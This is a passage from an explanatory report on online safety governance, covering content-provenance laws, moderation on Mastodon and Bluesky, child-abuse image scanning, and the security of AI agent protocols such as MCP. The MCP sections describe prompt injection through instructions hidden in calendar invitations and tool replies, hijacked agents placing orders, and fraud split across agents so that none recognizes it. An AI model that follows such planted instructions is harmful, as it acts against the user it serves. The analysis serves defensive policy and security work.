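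A 2025 amendment extends the California law to large platforms and device makers. From January 2027, large platforms must look for standard provenance data, let users see it, and not knowingly strip it out. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must offer labels. Article 50 places no equivalent duty on platforms that only host other people's posts. California's platform rule may do more than any duty on generators to improve the results Indicator measured, because many of the labels it tested were in the files but the platforms did not use them.

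Katz (2026), in *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label*, calls these laws the best chance of telling what is real. He works for a company that sells provenance technology. His examples of harms that labels might have reduced include a fake recording released two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, pornographic deepfakes of Taylor Swift, and a scam that used a deepfake of Canada's prime minister. A label might have helped the scam's victim if the scammer had used a tool that attached one. It would have done little for Swift, because such images humiliate someone even when every viewer knows they are fake. The EU has dealt with that harm separately by banning AI systems designed to make intimate images of people without their consent.

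### Who bears the cost of a durable label?

*Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025), a World Privacy Forum report, examines the labels as a new source of data about people. Manifests can be stored in outside repositories and can connect to identity systems and digital wallets. C2PA has moved personal identity out of its core standard, but the privacy of anyone who uses an identity extension now depends on whoever designs and runs that extension.

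Masnick (2026) describes a scenario from WITNESS, a human rights group that generally supports transparency rules for AI. A documentary filmmaker uses C2PA software because her distributors require it, and she gave her name, email address and country when she installed it. She then records evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to reporters anonymously. The label on her footage could help someone identify her, even though she has not used AI.

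California's amendment partly addresses this, because platforms must preserve data about the device or system, not the person. A unique number in a watermark can still lead to a record that somebody else holds. A platform that strips labels protects the filmmaker, but the watermarks that would restore a lost warning to an AI-made image could also restore the link between her and her footage.

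## Do open protocols keep users safer than platforms do?

When a social media platform removes the provenance label from a picture, the decision affects everyone who uses the platform. Some critics of the large platforms want to replace them with open protocols. Companies and volunteers would then run separate but compatible services, as they do for email, and no single owner would set the rules for everyone.

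The best-known case for replacing platforms with open protocols is *Protocols, Not Platforms*, an essay by Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt. He wrote it when politicians were attacking Facebook, Twitter and YouTube both for removing too much content and for removing too little, and the Knight First Amendment Institute published it in 2019. The essay helped inspire the social network Bluesky, whose board Masnick joined in 2024.

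### Masnick's argument

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People disagree about what counts as abuse. A company with one set of rules for hundreds of millions of users will always remove posts that many people want and keep posts that many people hate.
2. An open protocol separates the posts from the rules. Anyone can build an app or a filter that works with everybody's posts.
3. Users choose the filter that suits them. Few will want to adjust dozens of settings, but they can adopt a filter from an organization they trust, such as a civil liberties group or a newspaper.
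4. Users who dislike a filter can switch to another without losing their contacts, just as people can change email provider. Filter makers therefore have to compete, and the filters improve.

Masnick applies this to the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, whom the large platforms banned in 2018 after a long public fight. With competing filters, people who distrusted Jones would have blocked him early and popular filters might have dropped him later, so his audience would have shrunk without a ban, though his fans could have kept listening. PICS also depended on readers choosing among labels from many sources, but hardly anyone supplied or used them.

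Masnick admits that much of his proposal is speculative. Protocols may be too complicated for most people, and the existing platforms may be too entrenched to replace. Extremists may gather in their own corners, although he expects this to make recruiting harder for them. He also assumes that most objectionable posts fall into a grey area, but concedes that some material, such as images of child abuse, does not. He expects the police to handle such material much as they do now.

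Masnick also worried about how to fund protocols. Volunteers maintain many of them, and he cited OpenSSL, which a large share of websites used for TLS but which had one full-time worker when researchers found a serious flaw in it in 2014. He hoped that cryptocurrencies could pay for the upkeep of new protocols. The two best-known open networks have used other sources. Mastodon relies on donations and grants, and Bluesky raised venture capital.

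### How Mastodon works

Mastodon is free software for running a social network that resembles Twitter. It uses ActivityPub, a protocol that W3C published in 2018. Programs for sharing photos and videos use ActivityPub too, and people call the network of servers the fediverse. Suppose Ana has an account on server A, and Ben, who uses server B, follows her.

1. Ana writes a post, and server A stores it.
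2. Server A sends a copy to server B and to every other server where Ana has followers.
3. Server B checks whether its administrators have blocked server A. If they haven't, it stores the copy and shows it to Ben.
4. If the post breaks server B's rules, its moderators can delete their copy or hide Ana from their users. They can also complain to server A's moderators, who may ignore them.

Rozenshtein's *Moderating the Fediverse* lists four ways one Mastodon server can treat another. It can accept everything (the default), filter what arrives, show posts only to people who already follow their authors, or block the other server completely.

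When an ActivityPub server deletes a post, it can send other servers a request to delete their copies, but it cannot force them to, whatever rules their owners adopt. This independence is therefore an embedded property of ActivityPub. Whether an illegal image disappears from the network is an open property, because it depends on the owner of every server that has a copy.

New Mastodon users get the rules and block list of whichever server they join. Mastodon's official app suggests mastodon.social, which the Mastodon organization runs. That server's bans include racism, harassment, and anything illegal in Germany, where it is based. Some other servers list no forbidden content.

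### How Bluesky works

Bluesky's AT Protocol, which began as a research project at Twitter, splits the work by function. Different organizations can run each part, and each has a different power over an illegal image:

| Service | What it does | What its operator can do about the image |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Stores a user's posts and pictures | Delete the image or close the account |
| Relay | Gathers new posts from all the hosts into one stream | Stop passing on posts from that account or host |
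| App server | Assembles timelines, replies and search results for display | Keep the post out of every app that relies on this server |
| Labeller | Publishes labels for posts and accounts, such as "spam" | Label the image, so that apps can hide it or show a warning |

Bluesky runs the largest service of each kind, so its moderators can hide an image from nearly everyone with one decision, as a platform's moderators can. A person they ban can move to an independent host and stay visible in apps that use another company's app server, but not in Bluesky's own app.

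New users normally get an account on one of Bluesky's hosts, with adult material hidden. They also get Bluesky's own labeller, which they cannot turn off in the official app, and can subscribe to independent ones. So a version of Masnick's market in filters exists, on top of one company's compulsory filter. Little public data exists on how many people use the independent labellers. IFTAS (2025), a non-profit that supports volunteer moderators, closed its labeller and most of its other services when it ran short of money.

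*Seeing the Politics of Decentralized Social Media Protocols* (Oshinowo, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compares ActivityPub and the AT Protocol with two smaller protocols, using documents and interviews with developers. It finds that each protocol distributes control over identity, curation and infrastructure differently, in line with its developers' aims. Some of ActivityPub's first developers were LGBTQ+ people who had been harassed on Twitter, and its design lets a community block hostile servers. The AT Protocol's developers wanted newcomers to find it familiar, and its design lets one company offer a service much like an ordinary platform. Both groups therefore made important policy choices before anyone set up a server or a labeller.

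### Who benefits from a filter?

Masnick's filters protect the person reading. This works well for insults and spam, which do little harm if nobody sees them. But if a post shows the abuse of a child, or gives the address of a woman hiding from a violent ex-husband, the victim suffers because other people can see it. Suppose 99% of a network's million users choose a filter that hides the post. The other 10,000 can still open it, including the people who went looking for it. Masnick suggests that someone with a stalker could use software to search the network for threats and alert the police. That could help the victim find the post, but somebody still has to remove it.

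Filters that check posts one at a time are also weak against organized deception. *Securing Federated Platforms* (Roth and Lai, 2024) describes "Crystal Johnson", a Russian propaganda agency's Twitter account that posed as an African-American woman. Most of its posts were true, so a filter would have had little reason to block them. Platforms find such campaigns by comparing the behaviour of many accounts over time, but a small server has data on only a few. *Decentralised content moderation* (Friedl and Morgan, 2024) warns that local moderators often lack the data and tools to detect infiltration by bots.

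### Child abuse images on Mastodon

In *Child Safety on Federated Social Media* (July 2023), Thiel and DiResta tested how serious the problem of illegal images was by collecting posts for two days from the public timelines of 25 leading Mastodon servers. Microsoft's PhotoDNA compared a fingerprint of each image with those of known abuse images. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Addressing Child Exploitation on Federated Social Media* reports 112 matches and nearly 2,000 posts with hashtags that people use to trade such material. SiliconANGLE's *Stanford researchers sound alarm on Mastodon's significant child sexual abuse material problem* (2023) reports that the sample contained about 325,000 posts and that Mastodon had no built-in way to report the images to child safety organizations.

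Most of the matches came from one Japanese server, although some came from large mainstream ones. Many administrators had already blocked the worst servers, which kept the images away from their own users but did not stop the trade. The Stanford team had analysed Twitter in a similar way for an earlier report, but the Mastodon counts alone do not show that Mastodon was worse than Twitter or Instagram.

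The network's design makes scanning harder. If an image spreads to a thousand servers and each submits it to PhotoDNA, the same image is checked a thousand times. Giving every server its own copy of the database would avoid this, but criminals could get a copy and test which alterations escape detection. One proposal is for the server where a post originates to have it scanned and attach proof that other servers can verify.

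IFTAS later scanned posts for servers that asked for it. Its *Content Classification System Post Mortem* (2025) describes a 26-week pilot on eight servers with about 450,000 accounts. The servers sent IFTAS 3.9 million posts containing 1.86 million media files. After human review, IFTAS reported 80 files, or about 4.3 per 100,000, to the US clearing house for such material. All 80 showed real victims. Some people had opened accounts to advertise images for sale before moving to encrypted apps, apparently believing that nobody on Mastodon would notice.

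That is about 2 files for every 100,000 posts, compared with 34 matches per 100,000 in the Stanford study. The eight servers had volunteered for scanning and the Stanford sample included the Japanese server, so the lower rate doesn't show that Mastodon improved. IFTAS estimated that the whole network, with 1.6 billion posts, held many tens of thousands of copies of known abuse images. Applying the pilot's rates to those posts gives about 33,000. IFTAS thinks the true number is probably much higher, since criminals tend to choose servers with little moderation.

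IFTAS had to end the scanning for lack of money. Its *Funding Challenges and the Future of Our Work* gives a budget of $1.2 million for 2025 and 2026, much of it for legal work and human review, and says no funder had committed anything.

Server owners can get help elsewhere. Cloudflare was already offering its customers free scanning when the pilot closed. IFTAS's *IWF Offers Fediverse a Way to Block CSAM* (2025) describes a tool from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, that lets small services block known images before anyone can share them. Bluesky joined the charity in February 2025, according to IWF's *New partnership strengthens Bluesky’s ability to tackle child sexual abuse imagery* (2025). Mastodon's *Sovereign Tech Agency funding* (2026) announces a €614,000 German grant, part of which will fund a shared protocol for detecting spam and illegal material by mid-2027.

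That will be four years after the Stanford study, and server owners will still have to opt in, so Mastodon is again supplying a mechanism and leaving the policy to each server. Careful owners will probably opt in, but an owner who tolerates the trade in these images has no reason to.

### How other servers isolated Gab

Rozenshtein, a law professor, gives the strongest defence of letting each server moderate itself. He argues that a platform with a huge and varied group of users cannot apply one set of rules to all of them without angering many. In the fediverse, each community makes its own rules, and a user who dislikes them can take their followers, but not their old posts, to another server.

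His main example is Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Apple and Google had banned Gab's app from their stores. In 2019 Gab switched to a version of Mastodon's software, partly so that its users could reach it through other Mastodon apps. Eugen Rochko, who founded Mastodon, explained that he had no power to expel it. But the most popular servers each decided to block Gab, and eventually more than 99% of its users were interacting only with one another. Gab cut its remaining connections itself in 2020.

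The blocking of Gab is good evidence that independent servers can act together without a central authority, at least against a large and notorious target. It is weaker evidence that they can cope with thousands of small or disguised ones. Blocking also protected people only while they used other servers. Gab's members could still use Gab to harass someone or plan harassment, and the victim would no longer see their posts.

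Rozenshtein accepts that nobody can remove harmful material from the whole network. He thinks this may be the best available compromise when people disagree about what is harmful, because some can speak and others need not listen. He treats child abuse images and spam as a separate, practical problem. Servers could use the same scanning tools as platforms, and governments could prosecute server owners who refuse to act. The threat of new laws can also drive out lawful communities. Switter, a Mastodon server for sex workers, closed in 2022 because its organizers thought planned safety laws in several countries would make it impossible to run.

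### Volunteers and money

Rozenshtein wrote that only experience would show whether the fediverse could handle illegal material and spam as it grew. Roth, who had led Twitter's safety team, and Lai looked for an answer by comparing the moderation tools of centralized and decentralized services and holding group interviews with 32 developers, moderators and researchers. They concluded that decentralized services generally had weaker tools, and that nobody had found a lasting way to pay for safety work. They recommended shared responses to the worst harms, open rules for any shared system, funding for free moderation software, and ways for servers to exchange data.

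The latest figures suggest that money is still a serious problem. IFTAS's *2025 Social Web Trust & Safety Needs Assessment Report* (2026) covers 184 services, which host about 42% of known ActivityPub accounts. Only 8% pay their moderators, and about 17% have someone on duty around the clock. One moderator in five reports trauma or burnout. The services that shared their finances together raise $13,933 a month and have fixed costs of $21,402.

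The surveyed services have about one moderator for every 3,500 active accounts, compared with one for every 1,200 a year earlier, although the change may partly reflect which services answered. Meta had far fewer safety workers for its size. Rozenshtein cites the company's 2021 statement that 40,000 people worked on safety and security, or one for every 90,000 of its roughly 3.6 billion monthly users. But those workers were paid and had automatic systems that blocked billions of fake accounts, and Meta had spent more than $13 billion on this work since 2016. A volunteer who knows a community well can probably judge an argument between two members better than a contractor who has a few seconds to decide, but is much worse placed to stop a flood of fake accounts overnight.

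Overworked moderators often rely on other people's decisions about which servers to block. About 58% of respondents now use shared blocklists, up from 50% in 2024, and IFTAS says that small communities are adopting lists they cannot check. The Mastodon grant will also pay for software that lets a server apply somebody else's list automatically. Shared lists save time and spread warnings quickly, but whoever maintains a popular one can cut a small server off from much of the network, perhaps by mistake. IFTAS therefore wants servers to consider approving new connections individually instead of accepting everyone by default.

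### Email and the return of large providers

Masnick uses email to show that an open protocol pushes providers to treat users well, because a dissatisfied Gmail user can leave and still write to the same people. Nottingham, in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, a 2023 paper in the IETF's series, warns that although anyone may run a mail server, measures against spam have made this so difficult that most people leave it to a large company. If one of those companies classifies a small server's messages as spam, the server's operator has little recourse.

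Nottingham, giving his own opinion and not the IETF's, concludes that open standards are necessary but not sufficient to prevent a few organizations from gaining control. Large providers can spread their costs over more users, and they have more data to improve their services. Standards are also voluntary. XMPP, an open chat protocol, lets people on different services talk to one another, but many of its largest operators did not allow this. Meta's Threads, which has far more users than Mastodon, introduced its connection to the fediverse as an option that users had to turn on.

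Both open networks are already concentrated, though to different degrees. In IFTAS's survey, 47% of services have fewer than 100 accounts and 76% have no more than 10,000, so the largest quarter, about 44 services, must host over 90% of the survey's seven million accounts. Bluesky (2026) reports 41.4 million users at the end of 2025, up from 25.9 million a year earlier. Nearly all of them are still on the company's own hosts, though they could leave more easily than users of X could.

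Some concentration may make people safer. Nottingham says content moderation can benefit from central control if somebody holds the controller to account. He also notes that the organizations that govern domain names and web certificates are not part of the protocols themselves. People added them later, at points where everyone needed the same resource. A website needs a certificate that browsers accept, but a Mastodon server needs nobody's approval to operate, so no organization has comparable power over it. On Bluesky, the company does have such power, and users have no vote on its use.

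The two networks' responses to age-check laws reflect this difference. When Britain's rules took effect in July 2025, Bluesky required British users to prove their age before seeing adult material or sending direct messages. The next month it closed its app to people in Mississippi, where the law would have made it check everyone's age, and pointed out that other apps on the AT Protocol could decide differently. The Mastodon organization said it had no means of checking ages across the network and left the matter to each server's owner. Mastodon's software can ask new users for a date of birth but does not verify the answer.

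Those owners may not know what the law requires of them. Friedl and Morgan found it unclear whether a volunteer's server counts as an "online platform" under the EU's Digital Services Act, a status that can bring duties such as running a complaints system. Moderators in the IFTAS survey now want legal guidance more than any other resource.

### The platforms' own record

A platform can remove an image from its entire service, but its owner may stop trying to do so. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* reports that in 2025, after X dropped the outside company that had helped it detect child abuse images, NBC found hundreds of posts an hour advertising such material for sale. X said it was using its own technology instead. Platformer also reports that Meta followed X in cutting back moderation, though more cautiously.

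Meta still does far more than any volunteer could. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent more than 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the US clearing house in the last quarter of 2025. IFTAS sent 53 in half a year. Neither number measures how safe a service is, because a high count can mean good detection, a lot of abuse, or both. US law requires companies to report the abuse images they find, but not to look for them, so a service that never looks can legally report none.

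A fair comparison would run the same scan on posts sampled from X, Instagram, Bluesky and Mastodon, and nobody seems to have published one covering all four. The evidence so far suggests that a well-run platform protects victims of illegal images better than the fediverse does, because it can search for the images and delete them everywhere on its service. For people who want to avoid harassment, a small server with attentive moderators may well be better than any large platform.

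Open protocols also limit the damage when an owner changes policy. Someone who left X over its new policies had to leave their followers behind, whereas a Mastodon user can bring them to a new server. But moving helps only the person who moves. A child whose pictures are on the old server still depends on that server's owner, or the police, to take them down.

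## What do the protocols that connect AI agents leave to their users?

Mastodon and Bluesky carry posts between people. A newer group of open protocols lets software act for people, and some of those actions, such as deleting a file or paying a bill, are hard to undo. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal someone has set. The model only produces output such as text, so the agent needs other software to search a mailbox or change a calendar.

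Developers used to write a separate connector for each pairing of an AI application with a service. For 20 applications and 500 services, that could mean 10,000 connectors. If everyone follows one protocol, each application and each service has to support it only once, for a total of 520 implementations. The best-known such protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024 and handed to a new industry body, the Agentic AI Foundation, in December 2025. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the kits programmers use to build with MCP. Many of those downloads are probably automatic, so the figure is a poor guide to the number of users.

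### One tool call

An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as "find an event" or "move an event". It can run on a company's computers or on the user's own. Suppose Maya asks her AI assistant to move a dentist's appointment to Friday, and the assistant uses a calendar server.

| Step | What the protocol specifies | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Maya connects the server to her assistant | How the assistant gets permission, if the server asks for it | Whether the server asks, and whether Maya should trust it |
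| 2. The assistant requests a list of tools | The format of each tool's name, description and inputs | Whether the descriptions are true |
| 3. The model picks a tool and fills in the date | The format of the inputs | Whether this is what Maya wanted |
| 4. The assistant asks Maya to confirm | A recommendation to ask | Whether to ask, and what to show her |
| 5. The assistant sends the call | The format, and which server a permission is valid for | Which calendars and actions the permission covers |
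| 6. The server moves the appointment and replies | The format of the reply | Whether the server did what it reported, and nothing else |
| 7. The model reads the reply, then answers Maya or makes another call | How to report errors | Whether text in the reply can change what the model does next |

Step 4 is Maya's main chance to stop a mistake. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) says a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, but "should" in such documents allows exceptions. The Model Context Protocol overview seems stricter because it says applications must get explicit consent before using any tool. However, it writes this "must" in lowercase, and its introduction makes only words in capitals binding. The overview also states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

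MCP's designers could hardly have written otherwise, because the calendar server receives the same message whether Maya read the request carefully, clicked "allow" out of habit, or never saw it. Her consent is therefore an open property of MCP, which means it depends on whoever wrote her assistant. An assistant that asks about every call will annoy people, and one that works overnight can't wait for an answer.

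Step 7 is harder to protect. The model reads the server's reply as text, much as it reads Maya's request. If a stranger has sent her an invitation with instructions hidden in its description, the model may follow them, which is called prompt injection. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to clean up their output, but no format check can detect a hostile sentence. The protocol also requires applications to distrust a server's notes about its own tools, for example that a tool only reads data, unless the server is trusted, but it doesn't name any trusted servers.

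MCP does include some protections. Earlier versions only recommended that servers avoid questioning users unprompted. Under this year's revision, a server can ask Maya for information only while it is handling a request from her assistant (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The new message format enforces this by having the server put its question in the reply to that request. Every question therefore traces back to something that Maya or her agent started.

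### How authorization arrived

The first version of MCP suited programs on a single computer, where a server ran under the user's own account. Model Context Protocol (2024) already contained the principles about consent. But it did not require servers on the internet to check who was calling, according to Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. The developers added that part in stages:

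- In March 2025 they adopted OAuth, a standard that lets a user permit one program to use an account at another service without handing over the password. The program gets a token, a piece of data that works like a temporary key.
- In June 2025 they required each token to name the server it is for, and servers to reject any other. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that without this check, attackers can reuse one service's tokens at another.
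- In November 2025 they changed the preferred way for an unfamiliar application to introduce itself to a login service.
- In July 2026 they required applications to check which login service a response came from, whenever the response names one. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists this among several tighter rules.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization as a whole "OPTIONAL", although commentators sometimes call OAuth mandatory in MCP. The detailed rules apply only to those who choose to use authorization. A public weather server has no reason to make people log in, and a server on Maya's laptop can take its passwords from the laptop's settings. But the operator of a server full of customer records can also skip authorization and still comply with the protocol.

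MCP connects an agent to tools, and Agent2Agent connects agents to one another. Google announced Agent2Agent in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. Each agent publishes a card with its skills, its address and the kinds of login it accepts. Another agent reads the card, sends a task, and receives progress reports and a result. Neither agent has to reveal its model, instructions or tools. This lets rival companies' agents cooperate, but the first agent cannot see how the second does the work. A company can sign its agent's card, which proves who published it but not that the agent is honest or competent. The operator of the receiving agent decides what callers may do. If Maya's agent hires a travel agent that hires a payment agent, her approval of the first step has to cover later steps she never saw.

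### What the surveys found

Remote MCP servers respond to a standard opening message in a recognizable way, so researchers can find many of them by scanning the internet. Goldberg reported 1,862 such servers in *Exposing the Unseen* (2025). His team at the security company Knostic checked 119 by hand, and all of them listed their tools to anyone who asked. In December 2025, SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* reported that about 1,000 MCP servers had no authorization, based on research by the security company Bitsight.

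The counts for 2026 are much higher. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports 12,520 servers on 28 April and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Part of the increase came from finding servers that already existed, because Censys, which maps the internet for security teams, had started looking for MCP servers only on 24 April.

Zhou and colleagues probably conducted the most careful survey. They searched two databases of internet-connected machines for signs of MCP and found 28,715 candidates. They sent each one an MCP opening message and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. Two researchers reviewed a random sample of 100 of these and found one false match. Of the 7,973, 40.55% required no authentication, 30.45% used OAuth, and 29% used a fixed password-like key.

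*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports a more alarming figure, that 91.8% of 414 servers tested in July lacked OAuth, though some of these may still require a key. The comparable share in the larger survey is about 70% (40.55% plus 29%). The remaining difference between 70% and 91.8% may come from how each study found its servers.

An open server isn't necessarily dangerous. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues checked at random were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, but one was a company's internal customer database, which let anybody read more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. Censys found 1,056 services that advertised database queries and 687 that advertised control over the computer they ran on. It read the lists of tools without trying any, so some may not work. The most alarming server it describes was most likely a decoy for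 catching attackers.

Authentication did not make the other servers safe either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Some of the flaws could have let an attacker take over a user's account. Of the 2,428 servers with OAuth, these were the ones the team could test from outside, so they may not be typical. Still, their operators had chosen to protect them, and the protocol gave detailed instructions for doing so.

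The surveys show that thousands of operators left their servers unprotected. None of them covers servers on people's own machines or inside company networks, so they don't show what share of all MCP use is unprotected.

### Which flaws belong to the application?

In *It's 2 AM*, Bitsight's account of its search, Cruz blames "optional authorization" for many of the open servers. The sharpest dispute, however, is about servers on the user's own computer. An application starts such a server by running a command, and the server can generally do whatever the user's other programs can. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that in several products, outsiders could influence which command the application ran. OX asked Anthropic to limit the permitted commands in the official programming kits, which would have protected every product built with them. By OX's account, Anthropic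 declined, called the behaviour expected, and considered it the developer's job to check the input.

The maintainers explain in Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* that a malicious local server can already run any code, because the user has started it, and that the application that started it has full control over it. A message channel between the two can't protect either from the other. The maintainers write that this channel "is not a sandbox", meaning it does not confine a program, and that anyone who wants confinement has to provide it. They do accept responsibility for flaws in the specification and the kits, such as ways to bypass authorization.

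OX's damage estimates deserve caution because it sells products that detect this problem and counts every installation that might be affected. The maintainers are right that a tool for starting programs cannot distinguish useful commands from harmful ones. But they could have allowed only a short list of commands by default and let developers extend it. When many developers make the same mistake with one kit, as programmers did with libcurl's check of certificate names, changing the kit usually helps more than warning every developer.

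SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* criticizes this year's revision, arguing that it moves critical security duties from the protocol to developers and operators. Until July, a server could give each connection a session number and keep a record of what happened during the session. Now every request is independent, so a shop's server has to give the model a basket number, which the model repeats in later calls. The maintainers wanted any copy of a server to be able to handle any request, which makes large services cheaper to run. They also found that models work well with numbers they can see and pass between tools.

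The specification warns that such a number is "a name, not a capability". A Hydra program could not forge a capability, but anyone can type a basket number. The server should therefore check on every call that the caller may use that basket. If the server has no authentication, anyone with the number can use the basket, so the operator should make the number hard to guess and let it expire. The change may be smaller than it sounds, because under the earlier rules servers were already not supposed to treat a session number as proof of identity.

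### Who writes the rules now?

Application makers decide the most. They choose which servers to recommend, when to ask for consent and whether to offer an "always allow" button. Browser makers make similar choices through their root programmes, but application makers share no list of trusted servers, and a server that one assistant rejects can still work with others.

Registries are directories where developers publish servers. The official one checks that a publisher controls the name it uses but, as with domain names, this doesn't show that the publisher is honest. OX got a test entry that imitated a malicious server into nine of eleven registries. A census from August, *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), found that 41% of the servers in the registry it studied had published more than one version. Most updates presumably fix faults or add features, but the protocol lets a server change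 its tools at any time, so a tool Maya approved may now behave differently. Reputation is also of little help to her, because the median server had only one star, the mark of approval on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Companies can put a gateway between their employees' agents and outside servers to block some tools and record the use of others. The July revision makes this easier by requiring every request to a remote server to include its type and the tool's name in a header. The server must reject a request whose header doesn't match its contents. A gateway can therefore block "delete customer" without reading the rest of the message, but Maya has no gateway at home.

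Standards bodies and governments mostly supply advice, which operators are not obliged to read. In January, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, approved a catalogue of threats, *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026). NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) lists gaps that developers and operators must close before anyone relies on MCP where security is critical. The MCP project has its own security group, which works with such bodies. The Agentic AI Foundation acknowledges that security teams have difficulty enforcing policy when one application connects to many servers. Stanley, in *MCP security isn't inevitable*, argues that people building with MCP can still choose between points where somebody can enforce rules and defaults that favour convenience.

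### Infrastructure for agents

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed filling some of these gaps with shared systems outside the agents. They argued that even when a model is well trained, the people who deal with it have no assurance that a human will answer for its actions. They described three functions for these systems.

The first is attribution, which ties an agent's actions to a person or company. A shop might accept orders only from agents with a verified link to someone who will pay, and an independent body might certify how an agent behaves. MCP offers part of this. An OAuth token identifies whose account the agent is using, but it doesn't show the server whether Maya or her agent chose the action. Applications also just supply their own names.

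The second function is to shape how agents interact. Chan and colleagues suggest separate channels for agents, so that a website can slow or shut off automated traffic without locking out people. They also suggest ways for agents to make binding commitments to each other, and oversight layers through which a person or another program can step in. A company's MCP gateway is a simple oversight layer.

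The third is to detect harmful actions and undo them. If somebody hijacks Maya's agent and orders ten televisions, she needs a way to report it and the shop needs a way to cancel the order. The latest MCP revision standardizes labels that let a company follow one action through several programs, provided every program uses them. MCP has no general way to undo an action. Banks can often reverse a payment, but nobody can recall a secret that an agent has emailed to a stranger.

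The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization where Chan worked, expects private firms to build some of this infrastructure on their own and thinks governments may have to help with the rest. Experience so far fits that view. Anthropic and Google built protocols that make agents more useful, and shops want to know who will pay. But a firm that reports an accident mostly helps other firms' customers and may embarrass itself. A duty to report, or public money for a shared reporting system, could make reporting more likely. Governments might also have to decide who pays when an agent's order is reversed.

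The AI Disclosures Project, led by the publisher Tim O'Reilly and the economist Ilan Strauss, also thinks that agents lack important mechanisms, and like Buterin it uses "mechanism" in the economists' sense. In its view, a protocol for exchanging messages is not enough to create a working market in which agents and services can find one another, pay one another and hold one another to account. Under this reference's definitions, many of the missing pieces are policies that someone would have to choose.

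### Is safety a property of the model?

An application maker who leaves steps 3 and 7 of Maya's request unguarded is relying on the model to behave well. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that this kind of reliance is mistaken. Like Leveson, they held that safety depends on context. Their main example was a phishing email. A criminal can ask a model for a polite message urging customers to read an attached notice, and a real company might ask for the same text. The harm comes from the attachment or link, which the criminal adds later. The model lacks the information to tell the two requests apart, but an email provider can inspect the link and see who is sending thousands of copies. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that defences against misuse should rest mainly with email providers, browsers and others close to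 the harm.

Critics of this view reply that developers must provide some safeguards themselves. For a few harms, such as help with a biological weapon, downstream defences are patchy and a single failure could be catastrophic. When a developer improves a model, the change can also reach every application that uses it, including those whose makers never think about safety.

Agents have also changed the phishing example. In 2024, the model only wrote the email, which looked harmless by itself. An agent that registers a bank's misspelled name, builds the login page, sends the messages and collects the passwords has evidence of the whole fraud, and its developer can train it to refuse. A careful criminal can still divide the work among several agents so that none has enough information to recognize the fraud. When a stranger plants instructions in a calendar invitation, whether the agent follows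 them depends on the model. Better training reduces this risk in every application that uses the model, but no developer has eliminated it, so an application that lets an agent delete files still needs its own limits.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor again placed the main defences against misuse downstream. Developers and lawmakers have meanwhile added safeguards upstream. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with separate filters that check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Few people now seem to defend relying on the model alone or leaving everything to applications, and the argument is now about which harms each should handle.

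Anthropic's filters are outside the model, but Anthropic runs them, so application makers get them without doing anything. Such filters work only while the developer runs the model. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer can connect it to the same MCP servers without such filters.

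## Should safety rules be built into infrastructure at all?

Unlike Anthropic with its weapons filters, many people who design or operate shared infrastructure think they should not make safety choices for everyone else. Ian Brown, David Clark and Dirk Trossen describe two positions in a 2010 workshop paper, *Should Specific Values Be Embedded in the Internet Architecture?* One is that designers should build widely agreed values, such as those of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, into the internet and make them hard to overturn. The other is that the design should let different societies choose their own values.

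The case for fixing values takes five steps:

1. Every design makes some actions easier than others, so it favours some values even if nobody chose them.
2. Since designers can't avoid this, they should choose the values deliberately and openly.
3. Engineers' personal preferences are a poor basis for a worldwide network. The Universal Declaration is a better one, because governments from every region have endorsed it.
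4. Governments and companies under pressure will switch off a protection that is optional.
5. So designers should build the Declaration's values in where nobody can easily remove them.

The Declaration's rights are hard to build into protocols because they have limits. In his talk on human rights, Clark pointed to Article 29, which lets laws restrict rights to protect other people, public order and the general welfare. Article 12, for example, forbids "arbitrary" interference with someone's correspondence. A wiretap under a proper court order may not be arbitrary, but a protocol cannot distinguish a proper order from an improper one. Engineers therefore cannot build in Article 12 exactly as written. They can obstruct all wiretaps, which is stricter than the Declaration, or allow wiretaps and rely on the courts to prevent abuse.

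The opposing case begins with those limits:

1. Countries that accept the same rights draw the limits in different places. France and Germany ban displays of Nazi symbols, for instance, but the United States allows them.
2. Legislatures and courts have the authority to draw these limits, and engineers do not.
3. If a design permits only one answer, people who reject that answer will break the design or work around it.
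4. So the design should let the answer vary from place to place.

Step 2 is persuasive for a country with free elections and independent courts. Elsewhere, the "society" that sets the rules may be a ruler who imprisons his critics. Clark said he strongly supported human rights as a foundation for design, but he left open whether engineers should tolerate outcomes they dislike.

### The blunt instrument

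Opponents of fixed values also warn that a strict design can backfire. Suppose a government wants to block one encyclopedia article:

1. Encryption hides which article a reader opens, so the government cannot block that article alone.
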